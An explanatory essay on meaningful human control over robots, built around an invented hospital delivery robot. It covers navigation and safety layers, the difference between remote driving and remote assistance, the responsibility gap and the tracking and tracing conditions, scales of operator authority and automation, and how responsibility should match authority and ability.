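# Meaningful human control over robots: operator authority, automatic safety functions and audit logs

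## What do the operator and the robot each decide?

People have meaningful human control over a robot when their reasons shape its actions and someone can fairly be held responsible for them. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, but it applies to any machine that moves among people and works out some of its own movements, including everyday civilian robots that carry parcels along pavements or blood samples along hospital corridors. A person sets the robot's purpose, software works out its movements, and automatic functions stop it when something gets in the way. The software "decides" only in the sense that it selects one of several movements without a person's approval.

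This section's example is an invented hospital delivery robot. It travels the corridors at up to 1.0 m/s, slows or stops for obstacles automatically, and is one of eight robots that one person watches from a remote desk. An operator is anyone who gives a robot commands, on the spot or remotely. The person at the desk is a supervisor, an operator who monitors self-directing robots and steps in only when needed. The one-to-eight ratio is an assumption, but the rest is ordinary. Diligent Robotics (2026), which makes the hospital robot Moxi, reports five years of operations in over 25 hospitals. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated deliveries using records from a university hospital in Freiburg, with robots driving at 0.9 m/s and staff walking at 1.2 m/s.

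### One command, from the goal to the motors

Suppose a nurse puts a blood sample in the robot's drawer and the supervisor sends the robot to the laboratory, 180 metres away. The trip takes three minutes at full speed and the goal stays the same throughout, so a person has time to think about it, change it or cancel it. Software may also make some of these decisions. In Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, a dispatch program chooses between a robot and a human porter for each of about 360 requests a day.

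The robot then plans its route. Many robots use Nav2, a free navigation package for machines that run on the Robot Operating System. Nav2's *Navigation Servers* describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner computes a path from the robot's position to the goal and a controller works out how to follow it. The planner searches a map in which each cell has a numerical penalty that rises near obstacles. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) reports that the result is usually the shortest path that does not pass too close to anything. In its test of five planners on 1,000 random trips across a map of 10,000 square metres, average planning times ranged from 39 to 94 milliseconds. By default the software makes a new plan once a second, according to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, so the robot can detour around a trolley blocking the corridor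 without any action by the remote operator.

The controller then turns the path into a forward speed and a turning rate. Nav2's *Controller Server* lists a default rate of 20 such commands a second. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) used the same rate on a one-tenth-scale car in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, and each computation took under half a millisecond on average.

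A safety layer can check a speed command before it reaches the motors. Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, for example, compares sensor data directly with zones around the robot, without using the planner's map. If enough obstacle points fall inside a stop zone, the robot halts until they disappear. This is a protective stop, which the robot triggers itself when a person or object comes too close. A slowdown zone cuts the maximum speed by a set percentage. Another mode estimates the time to collision and reduces speed to keep the robot at least a set number of seconds from impact. If nothing triggers a zone, the controller's command passes through unchanged. According to Nav2's description, the software has no hard real-time safety certification. Robots that need one rely on certified scanners and motor controllers that do a similar job in hardware.

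At 1.0 m/s the pace of each layer translates directly into distance.

| Layer | Who or what decides | Pace | Distance covered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Supervisor, ward staff or dispatch program | Minutes | The whole trip |
| Route | Planner | Once a second | 1 m |
| Speed and turning | Controller | 20 times a second | 5 cm |
| Collision check | Safety layer | About 4 to 20 milliseconds per check | 0.4 to 2 cm |

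The last row includes only computing time, not the sensor's delay or the braking distance. The motors also do not always produce the motion the software commands. The small car that Saeed and colleagues tested ran faster than its commanded speed, although the simulated version ran at exactly that speed.

People make decisions at every layer, although a person appears only in the first row. Below the goal, they mostly decide in advance. Someone chose how much longer a route may become to gain clearance; Macenski and colleagues put the increase at about 5 per cent for the default planner. Someone can draw a keep-out zone around the entrance to intensive care, and the planner will avoid it on every trip. Someone set the size of the stop zone, perhaps larger at 1.0 m/s than at 0.5 m/s. By the time a child runs into the corridor, these choices are months old, and the supervisor may not know what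 they were.

Choices made in advance also determine what the robot does when it gets stuck. In the default sequence that Nav2 documents, the robot clears its obstacle maps, then turns a quarter circle on the spot, then waits five seconds, then backs up 30 centimetres. It retries the journey after each step that succeeds and gives up after six retries. Only then might an operator be told, and only if someone has added a step that sends an email or text message. No one authorises the quarter turn at the time, which matters more beside a patient with a drip stand than in an empty corridor.

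Newer robots have a learned model at the top level that reads instructions in plain language and proposes actions. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends keeping the layers separate, so that the model may propose a path or a grasp while local controllers enforce limits on speed, force and workspace. It also recommends that the model have no direct way to override the fast protection.

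### Driving, assisting and supervising

How much the person does can change within a single trip. Suppose an empty bed blocks the robot's way to the laboratory. The supervisor might steer the robot round it with a joystick. This is teleoperation, or direct remote control of the robot's movements. The supervisor might instead mark the gap on the left as wide enough and leave the driving to the robot. This is remote assistance, in which remote staff answer a question or suggest a path while the robot controls its own motion. SAE (2021), the engineering body whose levels of driving automation most carmakers use, makes the same distinction for overtaking, where a remote person may either perform the manoeuvre or only send instructions for it.

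The equipment on the desk does not settle which of the two is going on. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose a better test: where does the human input enter the machine? They divide a vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting. Input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators makes the person a remote driver. Input that feeds only into sensing or planning makes the person an assistant, even if it came from a steering wheel, because the vehicle can still check it, replan or reject it. (They use "teleoperation" for both kinds, as much of the road literature does; the narrower sense is the useful one here.)

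The test is a good one, though "assistance" can be more consequential than it sounds. Shi and colleagues point out that when an assistant declares an area drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had already detected. Its collision avoidance is then no longer reliable, so the assistant has to watch continuously until the manoeuvre is over. In the hospital, a supervisor who tells the robot that the dark patch ahead is a shadow takes on the risk that it is a cable or somebody's foot.

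Even in teleoperation, software sometimes controls part of what the robot does. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) notes that in recent systems for humanoid robots, a person guides the movements while onboard software keeps the robot upright. A remotely driven vehicle may likewise have software that blocks steering inputs that would cause a collision.

Supervising a robot is different from driving or advising it. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) describes an arrangement for ground robots in which the robot navigates while the human sets objectives and handles exceptions. *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators' attention, distinguishes supervisors who watch camera feeds continuously from those who respond to alerts. Supervisors may also have a few simple commands that are neither driving nor advice, such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a halted robot.

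Whether one person can supervise eight robots depends heavily on which problems that person is expected to catch. In its vocabulary for automated vehicles, the British standards body BSI (2023) excludes immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. It classes someone who monitors the surroundings in order to intervene in this way as a remote driver. These definitions cover road vehicles and do not bind a hospital, but if they were applied there, a supervisor expected to prevent collisions would be driving eight robots at once. If the supervisor's job is instead to sort out blocked corridors and failed deliveries, it is conceivable that one person could oversee eight robots, but the robots would have to prevent collisions themselves.

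In unsupervised operation nobody watches at all, and people learn of trouble from a missed delivery or a complaint. The label "autonomous" on a product is poor evidence that a robot works this way. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found delivery robots that seemed to find their own way through the streets while human field operators quietly followed them along the whole route. (Graded scales of autonomy try to bring order to all this, with mixed success.)

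### The people around the robot

The manufacturer and the hospital deploying the robot have more control over it than its supervisor does. The manufacturer sets the top speed, braking and default zones, and decides which commands the supervisor's interface offers and what the robot records. The hospital decides where the robot may go, at what hours, how many robots one person watches and what training that person gets. A supervisor may therefore miss a problem with one robot because the hospital also assigned them seven others.

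The person with the technical knowledge may be in yet another place. In *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022) describe designing hospital transport robots on the assumption that a technician would not always be on site and would often have to diagnose faults remotely. The technician may know the cause of behaviour that the nurse standing next to the robot can see.

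Ward staff are also operators of a sort, though they aren't usually called that. They load the robot, unload it and wipe it down after an infectious load. How often this interrupts them depends on the dispatch rule, which nurses and porters don't choose. In a simulation of one hospital, with assumed handling times, Siwek and Świetlicka found that 46 per cent of robot missions began when every porter was busy under a rule that forecast the staff's workload and tried to minimise late deliveries. The share was 18 per cent when missions were assigned at random. A rule that sent robots only when idle workers could serve them halved the calls on staff.

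Patients, visitors and other bystanders in the corridor never agreed to deal with a robot, have had no training, and generally cannot tell who is in charge of it. They may still end up helping to run it. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers staged a street robot that appeared to be stuck, and passers-by good-naturedly stepped in to help. They were wrong about where the robot's decisions came from. One researcher was driving it by remote control and another was choosing the phrases on its screen.

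### Why a moving machine differs from advice on a screen

A robot's wrong output is already a movement, so nobody can catch the error before it takes effect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the results as unsafe contact, damaged equipment and physical harm, some of it irreversible. Bad advice from a computer, such as a wrong drug dose, can also kill, but somebody normally has to read it and act on it, which gives a careful person a chance to notice the error.

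Speed makes this worse, because at 1.0 m/s the hospital robot covers half a metre in half a second. The same survey assigns rapid hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic local protection because people respond too slowly. It leaves people to handle matters that allow time, such as ambiguous situations, permissions and the choice of how to recover.

No one can judge whether a command is safe from its wording alone. "Forward one metre" is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous behind a patient on crutches, so whoever approves it needs to know the state of the corridor at that moment. Stopping is not always safe either. A robot that is balancing or holding up a load may do harm by going limp or freezing. The delivery robot stands on wheels and can halt without falling over, but a protective stop in a doorway could block a resuscitation team.

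Suppose the robot clips a visitor's heel. The hospital's procedures authorize the supervisor to stop any of the eight robots, but whether the supervisor could have stopped this one depends on what the screen showed, how long the warning lasted and what the other seven were doing. Control has to be "effective rather than nominal", as the survey puts it, so the supervisor needs enough information and time to use the stop button. The hospital can find out whether the supervisor had both only if there is a record of who or what was controlling the robot, when that changed, what information the supervisor had and whether anyone pressed the button. Without that record, the supervisor is the obvious person to blame because they had formal authority, even if they never had a chance to stop the robot.

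## What makes human control "meaningful"?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons added the word "meaningful" to exclude control that exists only on paper.

In March 2013 a British minister promised parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. The British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the promise in *Killer Robots* (2013) but pointed out that it excluded little. Someone always sets some of the terms of a mission, even for a weapon that picks its own targets, so a government could deploy such a weapon and still keep the promise. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start each attack, and those who weighed the information and carried out the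 attack would be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must at minimum involve more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

The phrase soon lost its last three words, "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists some of the resulting interpretations, such as control over weapon systems or over their critical functions, and urges people to specify what they want controlled. This advice is also good for a hospital. On the three-minute trip to the laboratory, the delivery robot's controller issues about 3,600 speed commands, and nobody could approve each one or would want to. Someone can deliberate about an attack because it is a single grave event, but most of a delivery robot's actions are too small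 and too fast for that. A civilian version of meaningful human control therefore can't depend on a person taking a positive action each time.

That requirement is awkward even for weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how soldiers already use weapons. At one extreme, they imagine a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. That person has no meaningful control. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre count that as meaningful control because the pilot uses the information to make a judgement. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a button press for each target. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding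 when to switch them on, and watching so that they can switch them off.

Horowitz and Scharre concluded that meaningful control has three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they have enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it. They warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude".

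The arms talks have still not produced a binding rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, held its review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries wanted to open negotiations on a binding agreement. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to it, while the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention works by consensus, so a single refusal can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the delegates settled on "elaborate, by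 consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Red Cross still calls for "meaningful human control", but the expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026).

### The responsibility gap

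In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a worry behind much of the debate about human control, the "responsibility gap", in which someone has suffered harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. People ordinarily hold someone responsible for what a machine does if that person knew the relevant facts and could have made it behave differently. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that nobody wrote and that its maker could not have predicted. Blaming the maker or the operator then seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless.

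The delivery robot's planner and stop zones follow fixed rules, so Matthias's argument applies only weakly to this robot. The argument would apply more strongly if the hospital added a learned model to interpret spoken instructions. But a responsibility gap can also arise with quite simple machines when the people involved know too little about them.

Compensation doesn't close the responsibility gap. A hospital's insurer might pay a visitor whose heel a robot clipped even if no one did anything wrong, because some kinds of legal liability require little more than a causal link. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw this contrast in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and warn that assigning responsibility to someone who lacked real control may be unfair and hard for courts to enforce.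 They ask instead what kind of control a person would need to deserve the responsibility.

### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Philosophers have long disagreed over whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. If responsibility requires a special human power to escape causation, then handing a decision to a machine seems to leave nobody responsible for it. Compatibilists deny that responsibility requires such a power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on a compatibilist theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it.

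A person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The process responds to reasons if, given a strong reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it and, in a broad enough range of circumstances, act on it. An agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help but cannot go out does not meet this requirement. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the process is not their own. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as their method, so they are responsible for the result.

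Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the deciding process beyond one person to include machines, interfaces and other people. In their account, the robot becomes part of how hospital staff act, and both parts of guidance control become conditions that the whole system of people and machines must meet.

The tracking condition requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. For the hospital robot, let P stand for "someone is in the corridor ahead". Tracking P requires two things:

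- if P were true, the robot would register a person and give way;
- if P were false, the robot would not register a person and would carry on.

Both are claims about what would happen, including in situations that have never come up, so the condition requires more than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but did so by responding to the snow behind the wolves. Similarly, a robot that has made a thousand night trips along an empty corridor without touching anyone may still be unable to detect a child.

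The same test applies to reasons. Suppose an infection breaks out on a ward and the staff want robots kept away. The robots' behaviour tracks that reason if a nurse can have the ward closed to them within the hour, but not if the change has to wait for the next software release, however well the robots avoid people in the meantime.

A robot does not have to be perfect to meet this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for each use, and they suggest that a service robot in healthcare should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop. Changing the surroundings can help as much as improving the machine. They give the example of a separate lane for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A fairly crude robot could meet the condition in a hospital service corridor, though it would fail in a busy outpatient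 department.

The tracing condition requires that a system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person must be in a position to understand what the machine can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects.

They need not be present at the accident, though. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. With robots, it may trace back to a different person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who rely on automatic collision avoidance but sometimes ought to override it. Pilots should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do so. If they could have checked and didn't, they are responsible for that omission, but if the designers made checking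 impossible, the designers are responsible. The hospital's supervisor has a similar duty to check at the start of a shift that the stop command reaches all eight robots and that the pictures are live.

Pressing a button satisfies neither condition by itself. Suppose the robot halts and the supervisor's screen offers a "resume" button, which the supervisor always presses because resuming has always been fine. The supervisor would press it even if a patient were lying just outside the camera's view, so the robot's movement doesn't depend on the strongest reason for it to stay still. If nobody has explained the blind spot to the supervisor, the movement doesn't trace back to an informed decision either, even though the press helped cause it. The same press could be part of meaningful control if the supervisor had a view of the floor, time to look and some training.

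### Two trips to the laboratory

A robot can be under meaningful human control when nobody is steering it, as in the case of a hospital robot carrying a blood sample at three in the morning while its supervisor is busy with another machine. When a patient steps out of a side room, the robot slows and stops. Before it entered service, the head of logistics listed what it had to give way to and had the manufacturer demonstrate this with walking frames, drip stands and a volunteer lying on the floor. The tests showed that the robot's scanner missed glass, so the head of logistics closed the glazed corridor to it. Nurses can close other routes from the ward desk. The head of logistics also knows that patients and colleagues will expect him or her to explain personally if the robot hurts someone.

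On an afternoon trip, an empty bed blocks the robot's way, and the supervisor takes over with a joystick. The camera does not show the floor beside the wheels, and using the joystick turns off the slowdown zone. The manufacturer's engineers know this and assume the hospital trains its staff to allow for it. The supervisor knows who will be blamed for an accident but believes the robot will still slow down for people. The robot rolls over the foot of a visitor standing beside the bed.

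Human control was not meaningful on the second trip, even though every movement followed the supervisor's hand. Tracking failed because the visitor's foot made no difference to what the robot did. Tracing failed because the engineers who understood the machine did not feel answerable for its use, and the supervisor, who did, did not understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap even if nobody intends misuse.

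### Putting the conditions into practice

Engineers can't build "responsiveness to reasons" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) proposes four properties that designers can work towards. Researchers have since tried to measure these properties in experiments.

The system should have a morally defined domain of operation, which covers where it ought to work as well as where it can. Engineers already specify the technical conditions, such as floor type, corridor width and lighting. A hospital may also decide that a robot should never enter a room where a family is sitting with a dying relative, even if it is able to. Someone had made choices of this kind for the night trip, but a hospital that simply accepts the default map has not.

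People and machines should have shared representations, meaning compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities. A robot's planner may represent a bed and a frail patient alike, as obstacles. It doesn't have to represent the patient as a nurse would, but the supervisor has to know that it doesn't distinguish the patient from the bed. On the afternoon trip, the supervisor was wrong about something even more basic.

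A person's responsibility should also match their ability and authority to control the system. The supervisor may be authorized to stop a robot but unable to do it in time, while a remote technician may be able to change the stop zone but lack permission. The hospital has to give the supervisor the means, or the technician the permission, before holding that person responsible for collisions. This property guards against the familiar injustice of blaming the nearest operator.

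Finally, each of the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to a person who knows they are responsible for it. The quarter turn that a stuck robot makes by default has no such link if nobody at the hospital ever chose it. A named person creates the link by reviewing the manoeuvre and either accepting it or switching it off.

These properties are easier to discuss with an engineer than tracking and tracing are, but they still don't identify all the people whose decisions matter. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to do that for autonomous systems in general. He criticises an earlier framework for weapons because it considers only the operator. His own framework breaks a system into its parts and places people, organisations and processes according to how close they are to the machine's operation. It draws on a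 "proximity scale" from research on automated driving, in which distal reasons explain why a system follows a strategy and proximal reasons explain how it carries the strategy out. Applied to the hospital robot, the scale might look like this:

| Who | Reason | How it reaches the robot | Time needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital board | Patients take priority over deliveries | Purchasing rules, permitted areas | Months |
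| Manufacturer | Avoid contact with people | Stop zones, braking, software | Weeks or months |
| Ward manager | Keep the doorway clear during rounds | Closed routes, permitted hours | Hours |
| Supervisor | Get this sample past this bed | Suggested path, stop command | Seconds |

The last column matters because control includes the ability to update a system, as Calvert and his colleagues argued in their work on vehicles. Regulators and designers do this from a distance by changing requirements or software, while drivers improve their own control through training and experience. A hospital could check each row of the table to see whether the reason listed there can influence what the robot does. I suspect that in many hospitals the ward manager's reason would have the weakest influence.

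The earlier vehicle research that Calvert describes also scores tracing, by rating how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. These scores help find weak points, but adding them together would be a mistake, because a single person has to meet the tracing condition. An engineer who understands the system but isn't accountable for it and a supervisor who is accountable but doesn't understand it would not meet the condition between them.

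### Are the conditions too vague to test?

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) notes that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use directly in policy or legislation. The tracking and tracing conditions are more precise than the phrase itself, but they depend on vague words such as "relevant", "sufficient" and "proper". A manufacturer could declare almost any robot compliant by deciding which human reasons are relevant after seeing how the robot behaves.

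Tracking can be defended on the grounds that it makes testable predictions. Once the hospital has written down what the robot must respond to, testers can put a wheelchair, a crawling child-sized dummy or a glass door in its path and count the failures. They can also ask a nurse to close a route, then time how long the robot takes to comply. Calvert describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini to make such requirements more definite for weapons, using if-then rules that link a system's task, location and way of working to the human control it needs. A hospital's rule might be that if the robot enters a ward during visiting hours, it must travel at half speed with a member of staff nearby.

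This answers the objection fairly well for tracking, if the hospital fixes the reasons and the pass mark before the test. Tracing is harder to examine because, although testers can quiz the head of logistics about the scanner's blind spots, a correct answer in an interview is weaker evidence of understanding than a good decision under pressure.

### Whose reasons count?

Suppose a patient wants the robot to stay out of the ward at night because it wakes people up. The nurse wants a blood sample to reach the laboratory immediately, and the hospital wants all eight robots in constant use. The robot can't respond fully to all three.

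Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should respond to. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, and the operator's need not prevail. They suggest that an automated car should follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. They also hold that people can have meaningful control without using it well. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and that control is why the commander is culpable. By the same reasoning, a hospital that runs noisy robots all night to save money may have full control over them and still treat its patients badly.

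The separation is sensible, but it has a drawback. Two inspectors could agree on everything the robot does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, because one thinks the patient's sleep is a relevant reason and the other doesn't. Testing can't settle this disagreement. The hospital has to decide on an order of priority, preferably with patients involved, and publish it. The order might be emergencies, urgent samples, patients' sleep and then linen.

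### Can control be spread too thinly?

Many people share control over the delivery robot, and each can blame someone else. Hepworth and colleagues think the fear of a gap in responsibility is exaggerated, at least for weapons, because a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment. Horowitz and Scharre also see nothing wrong with dividing the work, as long as each person answers for their own part.

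The afternoon trip shows why a chain of people is not enough for meaningful control. Many human decisions contributed to the accident, but no one who made them had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Someone needs to have both before the robot enters service, so the manufacturer has to disclose the limits of joystick mode, and the hospital has to give someone the training, authority and time to act on them. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is mainly meant to ensure that people can prevent harm, and only partly to find someone to blame later.

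It is less clear how much one person can be expected to understand. The same paper cites Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, from the robustness of its software to the training of its operators. It expresses doubt that commanders can be relied on to assess all of this. The head of logistics faces a milder version of the problem. The tracing condition allows people to rely on specialists, as pilots rely on mechanics, but if the robot becomes complicated enough, being "in a position to understand" it may come to mean little more than having its documentation.

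### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command" in military work. They argue that "control" suggests constant oversight, which is slow and depends on communications that an enemy can disrupt. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to Devitt (2023), whose version was inspired by directives in which patients state in advance what care they want. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

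Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle takes the detour even though its message does not reach the commander, who approves the decision afterwards.

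Under this proposal, the human's main task would be to set intentions and limits in advance, and accountability would depend more on the whole team's controls and norms and less on whether an individual can understand and override the machine. Setting intentions and limits in advance would change little for the delivery robot, whose supervisor already gives it a destination and lets it find the way. It is also compatible with tracking, which never required anyone to steer. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, so part of their disagreement is with a stricter idea than the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend.

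Team accountability is the riskier change in a hospital. An army unit has a commander, a discipline system and a long tradition of answering for subordinates, while a manufacturer, a logistics department and a contracted remote desk may have only a service agreement, and an injured visitor could be passed from one to the next. The military reasons for letting a machine exceed its limits are also mostly absent, because a delivery robot is not under fire and can usually wait if it loses its connection. The limits would need different numbers too. Five per cent of a three-minute trip is nine seconds, so a supervisor who asked for a report of every such delay would get one whenever a lift was slow.

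## How are levels of operator authority defined?

Limits that people set in advance work only if the supervisor, the ward and the technician know which of them may change what. Operator authority covers what a person may make the robot do and what its software will accept from them, including which automatic functions they can override. Engineers have mostly described it indirectly, using numbered scales of automation that run from fully manual to fully automatic. These scales grade different things, even though they look alike.

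### The main scales

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers could divide the remote control of undersea vehicles and their arms. At level 1, the person does all the planning and the computer only carries out the plan. The computer lists options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the person may accept or reject. At level 5, it acts if the person approves. At level 6, it announces an action early enough for the person to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10, it also determines whether to do the job at all.

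Suppose a bed blocks the delivery robot's corridor while the supervisor is busy with another machine. At level 5, the robot waits for approval and the blood sample arrives late. At level 6, it sets off after, say, ten seconds, although nobody has looked at the gap. The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale for someone supervising eight robots.

The ten levels combine who selects the action, who can stop it, and who is told about it. Levels 1 to 6 differ mainly in selecting and stopping, and the higher levels mainly in reporting. A robot can be at level 8 with or without a remote stop button.

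Machines also collect and interpret information before anyone chooses an action, so *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. At the blocked corridor, the robot's scanner gathers nearly all the information and its software calculates that the gap is 90 centimetres wide. The supervisor decides whether to go through, and the robot does the driving. Automation is therefore high for three of the functions and low for deciding.

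Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) adapted the idea to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They define ten levels by whether the human or the robot senses, plans and acts. Under "executive control", the human gives the robot only a goal, such as reaching the laboratory, and the robot does all three. The level can change during a trip. If the supervisor takes over with a joystick and the robot still steers away from walls, the level drops to "assisted teleoperation".

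The SAE levels for road vehicles run from 0 to 5, based on who drives and who takes over when the automation can't continue. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, it drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, it can bring itself to a safe state without that person. SAE counts only sustained driving, so a car that automates only emergency braking remains at Level 0. By the same reasoning, a protective stop would not change the hospital robot's level, though it may be the robot's most important function for a patient on crutches.

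Surgical robots have their own six-level scale of autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) traces it to an international technical report on medical equipment, which separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The scale combines these functions into a single grade, which can be no autonomy, robot assistance, task-level autonomy, supervised autonomy, high-level autonomy or full autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), a review of machines that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for sale, uses a similar scale and rates each robot by its highest capability. A robot that could drill one hole by itself would get the grade for drilling, even if the surgeon did the rest of the operation by hand. This makes some sense for a regulator who wants to know the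 most a machine can do alone, but it poorly describes how the operation as a whole is performed.

Definitions also differ in what they count as a decision. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a review of robots that help people through social interaction, records separately who controls a robot's movement, speech, facial expression, lights and display. Who set the goal doesn't affect the rating, so a robot that fetches food on a person's orders counts as fully autonomous if it handles every action itself. The delivery robot would also count as fully autonomous, although it never chooses where to go.

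### Grading the evidence

In July 2026, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposed a different kind of scale, from T0 to T5, that grades how well someone has justified trusting a robot with a particular task.

At T0, nobody has substantiated any claim, even if a demonstration looked good. T1 covers narrow, predefined behaviour within hard physical limits, with a person supervising continuously. At T2, there is good evidence for selected skills, but a person must be ready to step in promptly. T3 extends the claim to a whole task under tested conditions and requires the robot to slow down, recover or ask for help while it can still do so safely. A T4 robot can handle a defined set of foreseeable failures without an immediate human response. T5 adds a process for keeping the claim valid as software, sites and tasks change.

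An assessor would look at capability, safety, engineering, evidence and governance. Where safety depends on the weakest of these, the level could not exceed it. A robot with a very general learned model might therefore stay at T1 or T2, while a simple machine in a well-tested factory cell reached T4. A level can also fall, for instance if monitoring stops working or an incident remains unresolved.

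One person can't supervise eight robots continuously, which rules out T1. Prompt human help is also doubtful if two robots need it at once, so the hospital should want T4 evidence for any failure that needs an immediate response. But the proposal sets no numerical thresholds and is not a certification scheme, so two careful assessors could give the same robot different levels.

T4 also does not mean SAE Level 4. The survey lists both in the same row of a table, next to a level from robot maker AgiBot's scale of how general a robot's capabilities are, but warns that levels in the same row are not equivalent.

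### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Judging whether it is fair to blame the supervisor for an accident requires distinguishing between ability, authority, control and responsibility, which people often confuse. The level of automation doesn't establish whether blame is fair. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate meaningful human control to all four concepts in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

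Ability is having the skill and the means, including enough time, to notice what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. A supervisor who knows what to do but receives the picture two seconds late lacks the ability to prevent a collision one second away.

Authority is what someone may do. On a robot, it has to include what the software accepts, since permission to slow the machine is of little use if the interface has no command for it. A second kind of authority is the power to change who has control. For example, a supervisor might be allowed to drive a robot by joystick but not to hand the joystick to a trainee.

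A person exercises control over a robot by perceiving the situation, choosing what to do and acting so that the situation develops as they want. Supervisors have no control over a robot while they are looking at another one, even if they are trained and authorised.

Responsibility is a duty assigned to someone before an event and the basis on which others praise or blame them afterwards. People may feel more or less responsible than the rules make them.

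Responsibility should match authority and ability, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, and the match has an order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

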